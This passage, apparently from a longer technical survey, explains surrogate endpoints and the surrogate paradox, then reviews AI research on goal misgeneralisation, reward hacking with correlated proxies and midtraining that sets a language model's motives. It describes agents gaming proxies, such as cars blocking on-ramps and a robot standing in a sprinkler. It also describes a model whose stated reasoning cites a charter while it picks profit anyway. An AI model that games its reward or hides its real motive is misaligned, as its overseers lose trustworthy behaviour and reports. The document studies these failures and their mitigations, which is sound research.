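The drugs more than doubled the death rate. If the irregular beats had merely been a sign of a damaged heart, suppressing them would have had no effect on the death rate. The drugs must therefore also have harmed patients in a way that the count of irregular beats didn't measure, unless suppressing the beats was itself dangerous. Most of the additional deaths came from irregular rhythms, which fits the usual explanation that the drugs could provoke rare, fatal rhythms while suppressing the common, milder ones.

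The surrogacy condition failed. Patients who had few irregular beats because of the drugs were in more danger than those who had few without them. Similarly, moist soil is worth less after salty water than after rain. Discovering this danger required a trial that counted deaths. No number of records from untreated patients could have revealed it, because none of those patients had taken the drugs.

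### The surrogate paradox

Statisticians call it a surrogate paradox when a treatment improves the surrogate, and better values of the surrogate are associated with better outcomes, but the treatment makes the outcome worse. The heart drugs and the leaf fungus above are both examples. Irrigation makes moist soil more likely, and moist fields do better than dry ones on average, but irrigation slightly reduces the expected harvest. In both cases the treatment also harms the outcome in a way that doesn't depend on the surrogate.

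A hidden common cause can have the same effect even when the treatment affects the outcome only through the surrogate. Suppose each visit to a streaming service leaves a subscriber with fewer films they want to see, making them slightly more likely to cancel. Frequent visitors could still be the most loyal subscribers if having more free time makes people both visit more and stay subscribed, but a feature that did nothing except increase visits would lose customers.

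The paradox can also arise because the treatment helps some people and harms others. Suppose a drug raises the surrogate by 1 point in 80% of patients and lowers it by 2 points in the other 20%. The average surrogate rises by 0.4. But if each point improves the outcome by 0.1 in the first group and by 1 in the second, the average outcome falls by 0.32. A higher surrogate is good for every patient, but the drug lowers it in the patients for whom it matters most. If researchers know each patient's group, they can include it in X, and the surrogate index then gives the right answer.

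Even when surrogacy and comparability hold, the paradox can mislead someone who looks at the average surrogate instead of the index. In the example with three soil states, dry soil was worth 2, moist soil 8 and flooded soil 3. If most fields are either dry or moist, wetter fields do better on average. Flooding every field would raise average moisture but ruin many harvests. The index avoids this mistake because it assigns a value to each soil state separately.

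### Correcting for a hidden common cause

Hung and Chen (2026), in *The Proximal Surrogate Index*, present a method to correct for hidden common causes, which needs two further measurements related to the hidden cause. For job training, the hidden cause might be ability. The first measurement, W, could be a test taken before the training. It must not affect the treatment or the surrogate, or be affected by them. The second, Z, could be a survey of motivation. It must provide no further information about the late outcome once we know the surrogate and the person's ability.

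Simply adding W to the regression isn't enough. A test measures ability imperfectly, so the regression gives it too little weight, and part of the influence of ability remains mixed up with the surrogate. Hung and Chen use Z to find the right weight. In the historical sample they look for a function h, which they call a bridge function, such that

E[T | Z, S, X] = E[h(W, S, X) | Z, S, X].

When Z is informative enough about ability, this equation can hold only if h also gives the correct average outcome at each level of ability. The function h then replaces the surrogate index in predicting the late outcomes in the experiment. It gives the correct expected outcome under each treatment, even though its values are not the average outcomes that follow each value of the surrogate. Valuing dry soil at 1 instead of its average of 2 worked the same way in the field where dull weather accompanied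 rain.

Hung and Chen tried the method on a randomised trial of Job Corps, an American training programme for disadvantaged young people. They split the participants at random into two samples, hid the late outcomes in one and the treatments in the other, and used earnings and employment in years two and three to predict outcomes in year four. The random split ensured comparability, so any error had to come from a failure of surrogacy or from the estimation.

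| Method | Effect on weekly earnings in dollars (standard error) |
|---|---|
| Randomised trial | 15.30 (5.49) |
| Standard surrogate index | 7.05 (3.70) |
| Index with W and Z as ordinary predictors | 7.30 (3.69) |
| Proximal surrogate index | 16.43 (7.92) |

The estimate from the standard index is less than half the effect. Hung and Chen explain that trainees give up early earnings to learn, while able people earn more both early and late. In the historical data, low early earnings therefore predict low later earnings, even though some people earn less early because they are learning skills that will raise their later pay.

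The proximal estimate is much closer to the trial's estimate than the standard index estimate is, but its standard error is more than twice as large. Its 95% interval runs from about $1 to $32 and includes the standard estimate, so this single application can't establish that the method removed the bias.

The two measurements are also questionable. W was whether the person had a high school equivalency certificate, and Z was whether English was their first language. The method requires that the certificate be related to earnings in years two and three only through ability and the other recorded characteristics, but employers may well ask for one. It also requires that first language be unrelated to pay in year four among people with the same earlier work record and ability.

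Like the standard index, the method assumes that the treatment has no direct effect on the outcome. Hung and Chen checked this with the full trial data. Given the surrogates, assignment to Job Corps still predicted an extra $8.60 a week in year four. After they adjusted for ability using W and Z, the difference was −$0.13 and no longer statistically significant. But the standard error had risen from 4.29 to 9.47, so a direct effect of $8.60 remains quite possible. Training may have taught skills that employers began to reward only in the fourth year. The method could not correct for such a direct effect, and for the same reason it would not have prevented the deaths of patients who took encainide or flecainide.

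### Checking a surrogate across trials

Another approach looks at how a surrogate has performed before instead of assuming surrogacy. Researchers collect several trials that measured both the surrogate and the late outcome, estimate the treatment's effect on both in each trial, and check whether the two effects correlate across trials. Stijven and Gilbert (2026), in *Evaluation of Surrogate Endpoints Based on Meta-Analysis with Surrogate Indices*, call this the gold standard for evaluating surrogates.

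The method normally handles only one or two surrogates. Stijven and Gilbert extend it by first combining all the early measurements into a surrogate index, which they fit to the pooled participants of all the trials. If surrogacy and comparability held exactly, the effects on the index and on the outcome would have a correlation of 1. If they hold only roughly, the correlation still indicates how useful the index has been.

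Chance can make the estimated effects on the surrogate and the outcome correlate even when the treatment does nothing. For example, a treatment group that happens to contain unusually healthy people will do well on both. Sigerson and colleagues suggest showing this by shuffling the treatment labels in past experiments, which removes any real effects but leaves the estimated effects correlated. Stijven and Gilbert correct for this by subtracting the part of the correlation that they would expect from chance within each trial.

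They applied the method to five trials of COVID-19 vaccines, with antibody levels as the surrogate and symptomatic infection as the outcome. They divided one trial in two, which gave them six independent comparisons among people who had never been infected. The table gives the correlations for the surrogate index, with 95% confidence intervals.

| Surrogate in the index | Correlation across trials |
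|---|---|
| Antibodies that bind to the virus's spike protein | 0.34 (−0.46 to 0.85) |
| Antibodies that neutralise the original strain | 0.56 (−0.34 to 0.83) |
| The same, adjusted for the strains in circulation | 0.88 (0.34 to 0.95) |

The rows differ because of the two comparisons from the Sanofi trial. Without them, all three surrogates would have looked good. Antibodies against the original strain predicted protection less well once other strains were circulating. This is a failure of comparability, and adjusting for the strains partly corrected it.

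The main limitation is that six trials are too few to distinguish a mediocre surrogate from an excellent one. Stijven and Gilbert repeated the analysis with artificial data to see what would help. Making each trial more precise, by cutting its sampling variance to a quarter, barely narrowed the interval for the adjusted antibodies, to between 0.43 and 0.93. Using four copies of each trial, as if there had been 24, narrowed it to between 0.78 and 0.93.

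Even a perfect correlation would not rule out the surrogate paradox. If every treatment's effect on the outcome were 2 less than its effect on the surrogate, the correlation would be 1, but a treatment that improved the surrogate by 1 would worsen the outcome by 1. Researchers therefore need to look at the size of the effects as well as the correlation.

The results also apply only to treatments like those already tested. Stijven and Gilbert warn that their conclusions may not carry over to vaccines that work by a different mechanism or to new variants of the virus. Sigerson and colleagues report the same problem at online companies, where an index learned from experiments with notifications can badly mispredict the effects of changes to a ranking algorithm. Their participants agreed that nobody can validate a surrogate without running at least some of the long experiments it was meant to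 replace.

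## Trained agents whose proxy and intended goals agree only in training

Doctors and companies choose their surrogates on purpose, but a reinforcement learning agent can behave as though it wanted a proxy even when its designer rewards exactly the intended outcome. This can happen when the proxy and the intended outcome coincide in almost every training situation, because pursuing either one then earns nearly the same reward.

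Langosco and colleagues gave a well-known demonstration of goal misgeneralisation in 2022, in which an agent keeps its abilities in a new situation but uses them as if to pursue a different goal. They rewarded an agent for reaching a coin in CoinRun, a platform game with randomly generated levels. During training, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level. When they put it somewhere else, the agent still cleared the obstacles but often ran past the coin to the end. If the agent had fallen into the pits of a new level, that would have been a failure of ability instead.

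Langosco and colleagues found that the problem disappeared when the coin was out of its usual place in 2% of CoinRun's training levels, but they did not try smaller shares. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2025) compares two training objectives to study what happens when such levels are rarer.

### Levels that distinguish the two goals

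The main example is a mouse that searches a maze for cheese, which is usually in the top left corner. The true goal gives a reward of 1 for reaching the cheese, and the proxy goal gives 1 for reaching the corner. A level is one particular maze, including the position of the cheese.

A level is non-distinguishing if every policy that is optimal for the proxy goal is also optimal for the true goal. It is distinguishing if some proxy-optimal policy falls short of the best true return by more than a chosen amount C. Suppose the true goal is to reach the cheese and the proxy is to reach the corner of a maze. If the cheese lies on the only corridor to the corner, the quickest way to the corner is also the quickest way to the cheese, so training in that maze never penalises a mouse for heading to the corner. If there are two equally short routes to the corner and the cheese lies on only one, the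 maze is distinguishing, even though a mouse that happens to take the route with the cheese loses no return.

Non-distinguishing levels therefore require only the weakest grade of behavioural equivalence, which is agreement about the best policies, and only in one direction. A mouse that wants cheese may stop in the corridor and never reach the corner, but that doesn't matter because the worry is about mice that pursue the corner.

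Abdel Sadek and colleagues call a change of distribution proxy-distinguishing if distinguishing levels make up a share α of training and a larger share β of deployment. The worst case is an α near 0 and a β near 1. If the cheese is in the corner in 99% of training mazes but only 5% of deployment mazes, reaching the corner is worth 0.99 pieces of cheese on average in training and 0.05 in deployment.

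### What near-optimal training permits

The standard objective is to maximise the average return over the training levels, where returns lie between 0 and 1. Training rarely finds the best policy, so the analysis counts training as successful if the policy's average return is within ε of the maximum.

The first theorem states that if α ≤ ε, some policy passes this test, is optimal for the proxy in deployment, and loses more than βC there under the true goal. One such policy is best for the proxy in every level but falls short by more than C under the true goal in the distinguishing levels. It loses nothing in the non-distinguishing levels and at most 1 in each distinguishing level, so its average loss in training is at most α, which is within the tolerance. In deployment it loses more than C in a share β of the levels, so its average loss is more than βC. With α = 0.01, ε = 0.02, C = 0.5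 and β = 0.9, it loses at most 0.01 in training and more than 0.45 in deployment.

The theorem shows only that such a policy is possible. Whether training finds it depends on which policies a network learns most easily, and Abdel Sadek and colleagues do not model this.

The alternative objective uses regret, the difference between the best possible return in a level and the return the policy gets. An adversary who sees the policy could pick the distribution of levels that maximizes the policy's expected regret. Minimax expected regret, a criterion that goes back to Savage, means choosing the policy for which this worst case is smallest.

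The second theorem states that any policy within ε of the best by this standard has a regret of at most ε under every distribution over the same levels. If the policy can see the whole level, one policy can do as well as possible in every level, so the smallest worst-case regret is zero. A policy within ε of zero has a regret of at most ε under the worst distribution the adversary can choose, and therefore under the deployment distribution too. A mouse that always goes to the corner doesn't meet this standard, because the adversary can move the cheese. If the mouse can't see the whole level, the bound also has to include the regret no policy could avoid.

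It matters that the adversary maximises regret rather than minimising reward, because an adversary that minimised reward could wall off the cheese, and a mouse learns nothing from a maze in which every policy scores zero. Abdel Sadek and colleagues show that training against a reward-minimising adversary can still produce goal misgeneralisation when some levels offer little reward under any policy.

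### Mazes, dishes, keys and chests

They tested both objectives in three grid worlds, varying α from one distinguishing level in 100,000 to one in ten. In separate runs, they also trained with no distinguishing levels and with only distinguishing levels. The table's last column gives the approximate share of distinguishing levels at which agents given ordinary training on a fixed mixture began to generalise correctly.

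| Environment | Usual training level | Distinguishing level | Share needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cheese in the Corner | Cheese in the corner | Cheese elsewhere | 10% |
| Cheese on a Dish | Cheese and dish together | Cheese and dish apart | 1% |
| Keys and Chests | 3 keys, 10 chests | 10 keys, 3 chests | 10% |

With smaller shares, the policies still did well in the usual levels and earned the proxy's reward in the distinguishing ones, so they could still find their way through a maze. The 2% that was enough in CoinRun is therefore not a general threshold.

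Keys and Chests also shows that the value of a means depends on the environment. Every key opens a chest when there are three keys and ten chests, but seven keys are worthless when there are ten keys and three chests. An agent that has learned a fixed value for keys will keep collecting the worthless ones.

For minimax regret, Abdel Sadek and colleagues used two methods that store levels where the policy's regret seems high and train on them. The simpler method only reuses levels it has already seen, while ACCEL also makes small random changes to stored levels. In Cheese in the Corner, both generalised correctly when 1% of levels were distinguishing, a tenth of the share ordinary training needed. When a separate algorithm calculated the exact best possible return in each maze and ACCEL used it to estimate regret, ACCEL generalised well in all three environments at every positive share of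 distinguishing levels, even one in 100,000.

Other combinations failed once distinguishing levels became rare enough. A method that rarely encounters distinguishing levels has few to store, and ACCEL's changes could not turn an ordinary level into a distinguishing one. In a further test where the changes could do this, ACCEL prevented goal misgeneralisation even though the original training levels included no distinguishing ones.

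The clearest failure came in Keys and Chests. Without a program to solve each level, ACCEL estimates the best possible return from the highest return the agent has achieved on that level. In levels with few chests, the agent rarely gets a high return by luck, so this estimate is too low and the regret looks small. With this estimate, ACCEL did worse than ordinary training. The theorem assumes an adversary that can recognise regret, which requires knowing how well a better policy would have done.

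These experiments measure the mouse's behaviour, which leaves its goal uncertain. Abdel Sadek and colleagues also placed the cheese in 122 positions in one maze. With better training methods and larger shares of distinguishing levels, the mouse reached the cheese in more of these positions. Neither goal fully explains a mouse that finds the cheese in some positions and misses it in others. It may tend to run up and to the left and turn aside only for cheese it passes. Even a mouse with no regret in any maze might be pursuing anything that accompanies the cheese in all of them, such as its colour.

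### When nobody can give the correct reward

The theorem and the experiments assume that the designer can include distinguishing levels in training and reward the agent correctly on them. The second assumption fails if the two goals differ only where the designer can't tell which outcome occurred.

*The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Friedl, Ward and colleagues, 2026) uses causal influence diagrams to analyse a case of this kind. A system answers questions about the weather from a station's measurements. Its developers can check its answers about temperature, but the station does not record sunshine, so their feedback can't depend on whether the sun was out. The developers want the system to report what it believes, but a system that gives whatever answer people would judge to be true behaves identically as long as those judgements are correct.

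Friedl and colleagues prove that no training strategy based on feedback about behaviour can guarantee an honest system, even if all the feedback during training is correct. Selecting systems that adapt optimally to every change in the environment doesn't help, because a system that predicts human judgements can adapt just as well. Minimax regret would not help either if the adversary calculated regret from the same judgements, because an honest answer would have positive regret where people are mistaken.

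Like the first theorem about the mouse, this result shows that the unwanted system is possible but not how likely it is. It also doesn't rule out strategies that examine the system's internal workings, though these face the difficulties described earlier.

### Shifts that the agent causes

In the maze, somebody else moves the cheese, but an agent can also cause the shift itself by optimising the proxy. *Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) studies this in a traffic simulator where a few self-driving cars share a motorway with human drivers. The designer wants to minimise total commuting time and uses average speed as a proxy. When people drive normally, higher speeds go with shorter commutes. But cars trained to maximise average speed learn to block the on-ramps, so traffic on the motorway flows freely while the cars on the ramps wait indefinitely.

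Laidlaw and colleagues define a proxy relative to a base policy, here ordinary human driving. A proxy reward is r-correlated if it has a correlation of r > 0 with the true reward over the states and actions that occur under the base policy. Reward hacking occurs when a policy optimised for such a proxy earns less true reward than the base policy.

This is a much weaker condition than screening off, which has to hold across all policies. A correlation describes a single policy, and situations that are rare under that policy hardly affect it. Suppose the grower tosses a coin each season to decide whether to irrigate. The correlation between the soil's utility (8 or 2) and the harvest's (10 or 0) is then 0.59. If the grower also pumps salty water in 1% of seasons, the correlation only falls to 0.58. Yet a grower who maximised soil utility would always pump salty water and lose most harvests.

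Screening off doesn't require a high correlation, either. In the coin-tossing case without salty water, the soil screens off the harvest completely, but the correlation is only 0.59 because the harvest also depends on luck.

### Staying close to the base policy

The cars fail because they bring about situations in which the correlation no longer holds. Laidlaw and colleagues therefore penalise a policy for producing states and actions that are unusual under the base policy. Let Δ_T and Δ_S be a policy's gains in true and proxy reward over the base policy, and let σ_T and σ_S be the standard deviations of the two rewards under the base policy. They prove that

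Δ_T / σ_T ≥ (1/r) [Δ_S / σ_S − √((1 − r²) χ²)].

The quantity χ² measures how far the new policy's distribution of states and actions is from the base policy's. It is the ratio of each state-action pair's new probability to its old one, averaged under the new policy, minus 1. The result requires that the new policy never reach a state-action pair that the base policy never reaches.

In the grower example, the base policy is the coin toss, and a state is a combination of soil and harvest. Always irrigating raises the expected soil utility from 5.6 to 7.4. It makes each outcome with moist soil 1.5 times as likely and each outcome with dry soil a quarter as likely, so χ² is 0.9 × 1.5 + 0.1 × 0.25 − 1 = 0.375. The bound guarantees a gain of at least 1.0 in the harvest's utility.

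The table compares this with always pumping salty water. The fourth column gives a newer bound, which the next part explains.

| Policy | Gain in soil utility | Guaranteed harvest gain, 2024 bound | Guaranteed harvest gain, 2026 bound | Actual harvest gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always irrigate | 1.8 | 1.0 | 1.8 | 1.8 |
| Always pump salty water | 2.3 | −9.3 | −6.6 | −4.6 |

Salty water scores higher on soil utility alone, but it makes moist soil with a failed harvest more than seven times as common as under the coin toss, so the penalty is large. A grower who maximised the bound would irrigate with fresh water.

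Laidlaw and colleagues tested the penalty in five simulations, including the traffic one. In the second, a policy set lockdown rules during a pandemic, and the proxy left out their political cost. In the third, a policy gave insulin to patients with diabetes, and the proxy rewarded saving money on insulin. In the fourth, a robot that was supposed to water tomatoes received extra proxy reward for standing in a sprinkler, where every tomato appears watered. The fifth trained a chatbot, with a small model of human preferences as the proxy and a larger one as the true reward. The table gives the median true reward across five training runs.

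| Simulation | Base policy | Trained on the proxy alone | Trained on the proxy with a penalty | Trained on the true reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic (thousands) | −2.28 | −57.38 | −1.15 | −0.93 |
| Pandemic | −12.26 | −29.57 | −11.17 | −2.65 |
| Insulin (thousands) | −72.6 | −599.0 | −47.6 | −43.4 |
| Tomatoes | 5.86 | 2.35 | 9.17 | 8.54 |
| Chatbot | 16.37 | 9.16 | 16.94 | – |

Optimising the proxy alone did worse than the base policy in every environment, while adding the penalty did better. For traffic and insulin, the penalty closed most of the gap between the base policy and the policy trained on the true reward. For the pandemic, it closed only about a ninth of the gap. For the tomatoes, the penalised policy beat the one trained on the true reward, so the last column is not a strict upper limit.

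Chatbot developers already use a similar penalty, but it compares the actions the two policies choose in each state instead of the states they reach. The two comparisons are equivalent for a chatbot that gives a single answer, but not for insulin dosing. Giving slightly less insulin each time looks harmless in a comparison of single doses, but over time it takes the patient's blood sugar far outside the healthy range. With the penalty on actions, the median true reward was −74.8 thousand, slightly worse than the base policy's.

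These figures use the penalty strength that gave the best true reward. In practice, a designer who needs a proxy cannot measure the true reward, so they could not choose the strength this way.

The penalty also leaves the learned goal uncertain. A car can keep the on-ramp clear because human drivers do, without having learned that commuting time matters. Such a car might block the ramp as soon as somebody removed the penalty.

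### Planning for the worst true reward

Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, start from the same definition but consider every true reward function that has correlation r with the proxy. They work out which of these would be worst for a given policy, then choose the policy that does best in its worst case. In the notation above, their bound is

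Δ_T / σ_T ≥ r Δ_S / σ_S − √(1 − r²) √(χ² − (Δ_S / σ_S)²).

This bound is never lower than the earlier one, because the part of the change in distribution that consists of getting more of the proxy is no longer penalized. When the grower always irrigates, that part is the whole change. Both χ² and (Δ_S / σ_S)² are 0.375, so the penalty disappears and the bound equals the true gain of 1.8. This happens because the soil has just two states and is sufficient for the policy, meaning that irrigating changes the probabilities of the outcomes only through the soil. Salty water changes how often a harvest follows moist soil, so most of its penalty remains.

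Liu and colleagues also found that the earlier method undertrained the second neural network it uses to estimate the ratios in χ². The resulting policies still visited states and actions that were rare or absent under the base policy. Training the second network more thoroughly greatly reduced these visits.

Their own policies had better worst-case rewards than the earlier method's, which is unsurprising because they optimised the worst-case reward. The policies also stayed competitive on the true reward. In the traffic and pandemic simulations, they also averaged results over 1,000 randomly drawn reward functions at each of several correlations, and their policies were generally better and more consistent.

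The method still needs a value for the correlation r, which nobody can calculate without the true reward. Liu and colleagues tried several values and kept the one whose policy performed best in the worst case. The chosen values ranged from 0.3 for traffic to 0.9 for insulin. If the real correlation is lower than the chosen value, the guarantee does not apply.

Another remedy is to correct the proxy in the situations an agent reaches by optimising it. Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill (2025), in *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking*, first train a policy on the proxy. They then ask people to compare its behaviour with a reference policy's, and use these preferences to learn a correction that is added to the reward. The correction tends to lower the reward for behaviour that people reject, and leaves the proxy mostly unchanged where it already matches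 their preferences. They then repeat the process with the corrected reward.

The correction can depend on the action as well as on the states before and after it. It could therefore lower the value of soil moistened by salty water without lowering the value of other moist soil. On benchmarks for reward hacking, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues report that learning the correction needed far fewer preferences than learning a reward from scratch. But a mathematical model generated those preferences using the true reward. A person who can't tell which outcome is better could not supply the correction.

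### One set of examples, two motives

An experimenter can choose in advance which of two goals a language model will learn from the same examples. In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) trained two copies of a model to express the same preferences about cheese, such as cream cheese over Brie. Before that, they had trained one copy on documents that attributed these preferences to a liking for affordable things, and the other on documents that attributed them to a liking for American things. After both stages, the first copy preferred cheaper art and transport, and the second endorsed more pro-American political opinions.

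Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining*, tested how robust this effect is. Their models chose which of five ships to send on a trading run, either to maximise profit or to satisfy a charter with seven clauses. They trained one copy of the model on documents about dispatchers who follow the charter, and another on documents about dispatchers who maximise profit. Each set contained 190 million tokens, the short pieces of text that language models process. They then trained both copies on the same 8,192 examples, in which the two motives always lead to the same choice of ship.

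The test used new cases in which the two motives lead to different choices of ship. The copy that had read about the charter followed it in 90% of these cases, and the copy that had read about profit chose the more profitable ship in 92%. The examples had fitted both motives perfectly, so the difference in behavior came from the earlier documents.

Baines and colleagues then replaced 164 of the examples, or 2%, with cases favouring the opposite motive to the one in the documents. After this change, the charter copy followed the charter only 13% of the time. The profit copy chose profit 46% of the time, which is closer to indifference than to a reversal. A model that always followed the charter would have matched 98% of the examples given to the charter copy. By the reasoning of the first theorem about the mouse, a tolerance of 2% would have permitted such a model, but training did not produce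 one.

Asking the models about their motives did not reveal the change. The answers of the charter copy trained on the altered examples still showed knowledge of the clauses, and they stated a preference for rules over profit about as often as those of the copy trained on the original examples. In a related experiment, Baines and colleagues trained a different model on the same ambiguous task, using reinforcement learning instead of examples. When that model reasoned in writing before choosing, it often discussed the charter, sometimes quoting it word for word, and then picked the profitable ship anyway.

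The same ambiguity can arise within a single motive. In another test, all the examples followed the charter but involved only five of its seven clauses, so they were equally consistent with following all seven and with following only those five. On cases involving the other two clauses, a model that had read about all seven complied 53% of the time, compared with 19% for a model that had never read about the charter.

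It is still unclear what goal the charter copy had after training with the 2% of conflicting examples. It followed the charter less often when doing so cost more money, whereas the cost hardly affected the choices of the copy trained on the original examples. The charter copy's goal may have included both following the charter and making money. It could equally have been pursuing only profit and making more mistakes when little money was at stake, as the model of imperfect choice behind MEG would predict.
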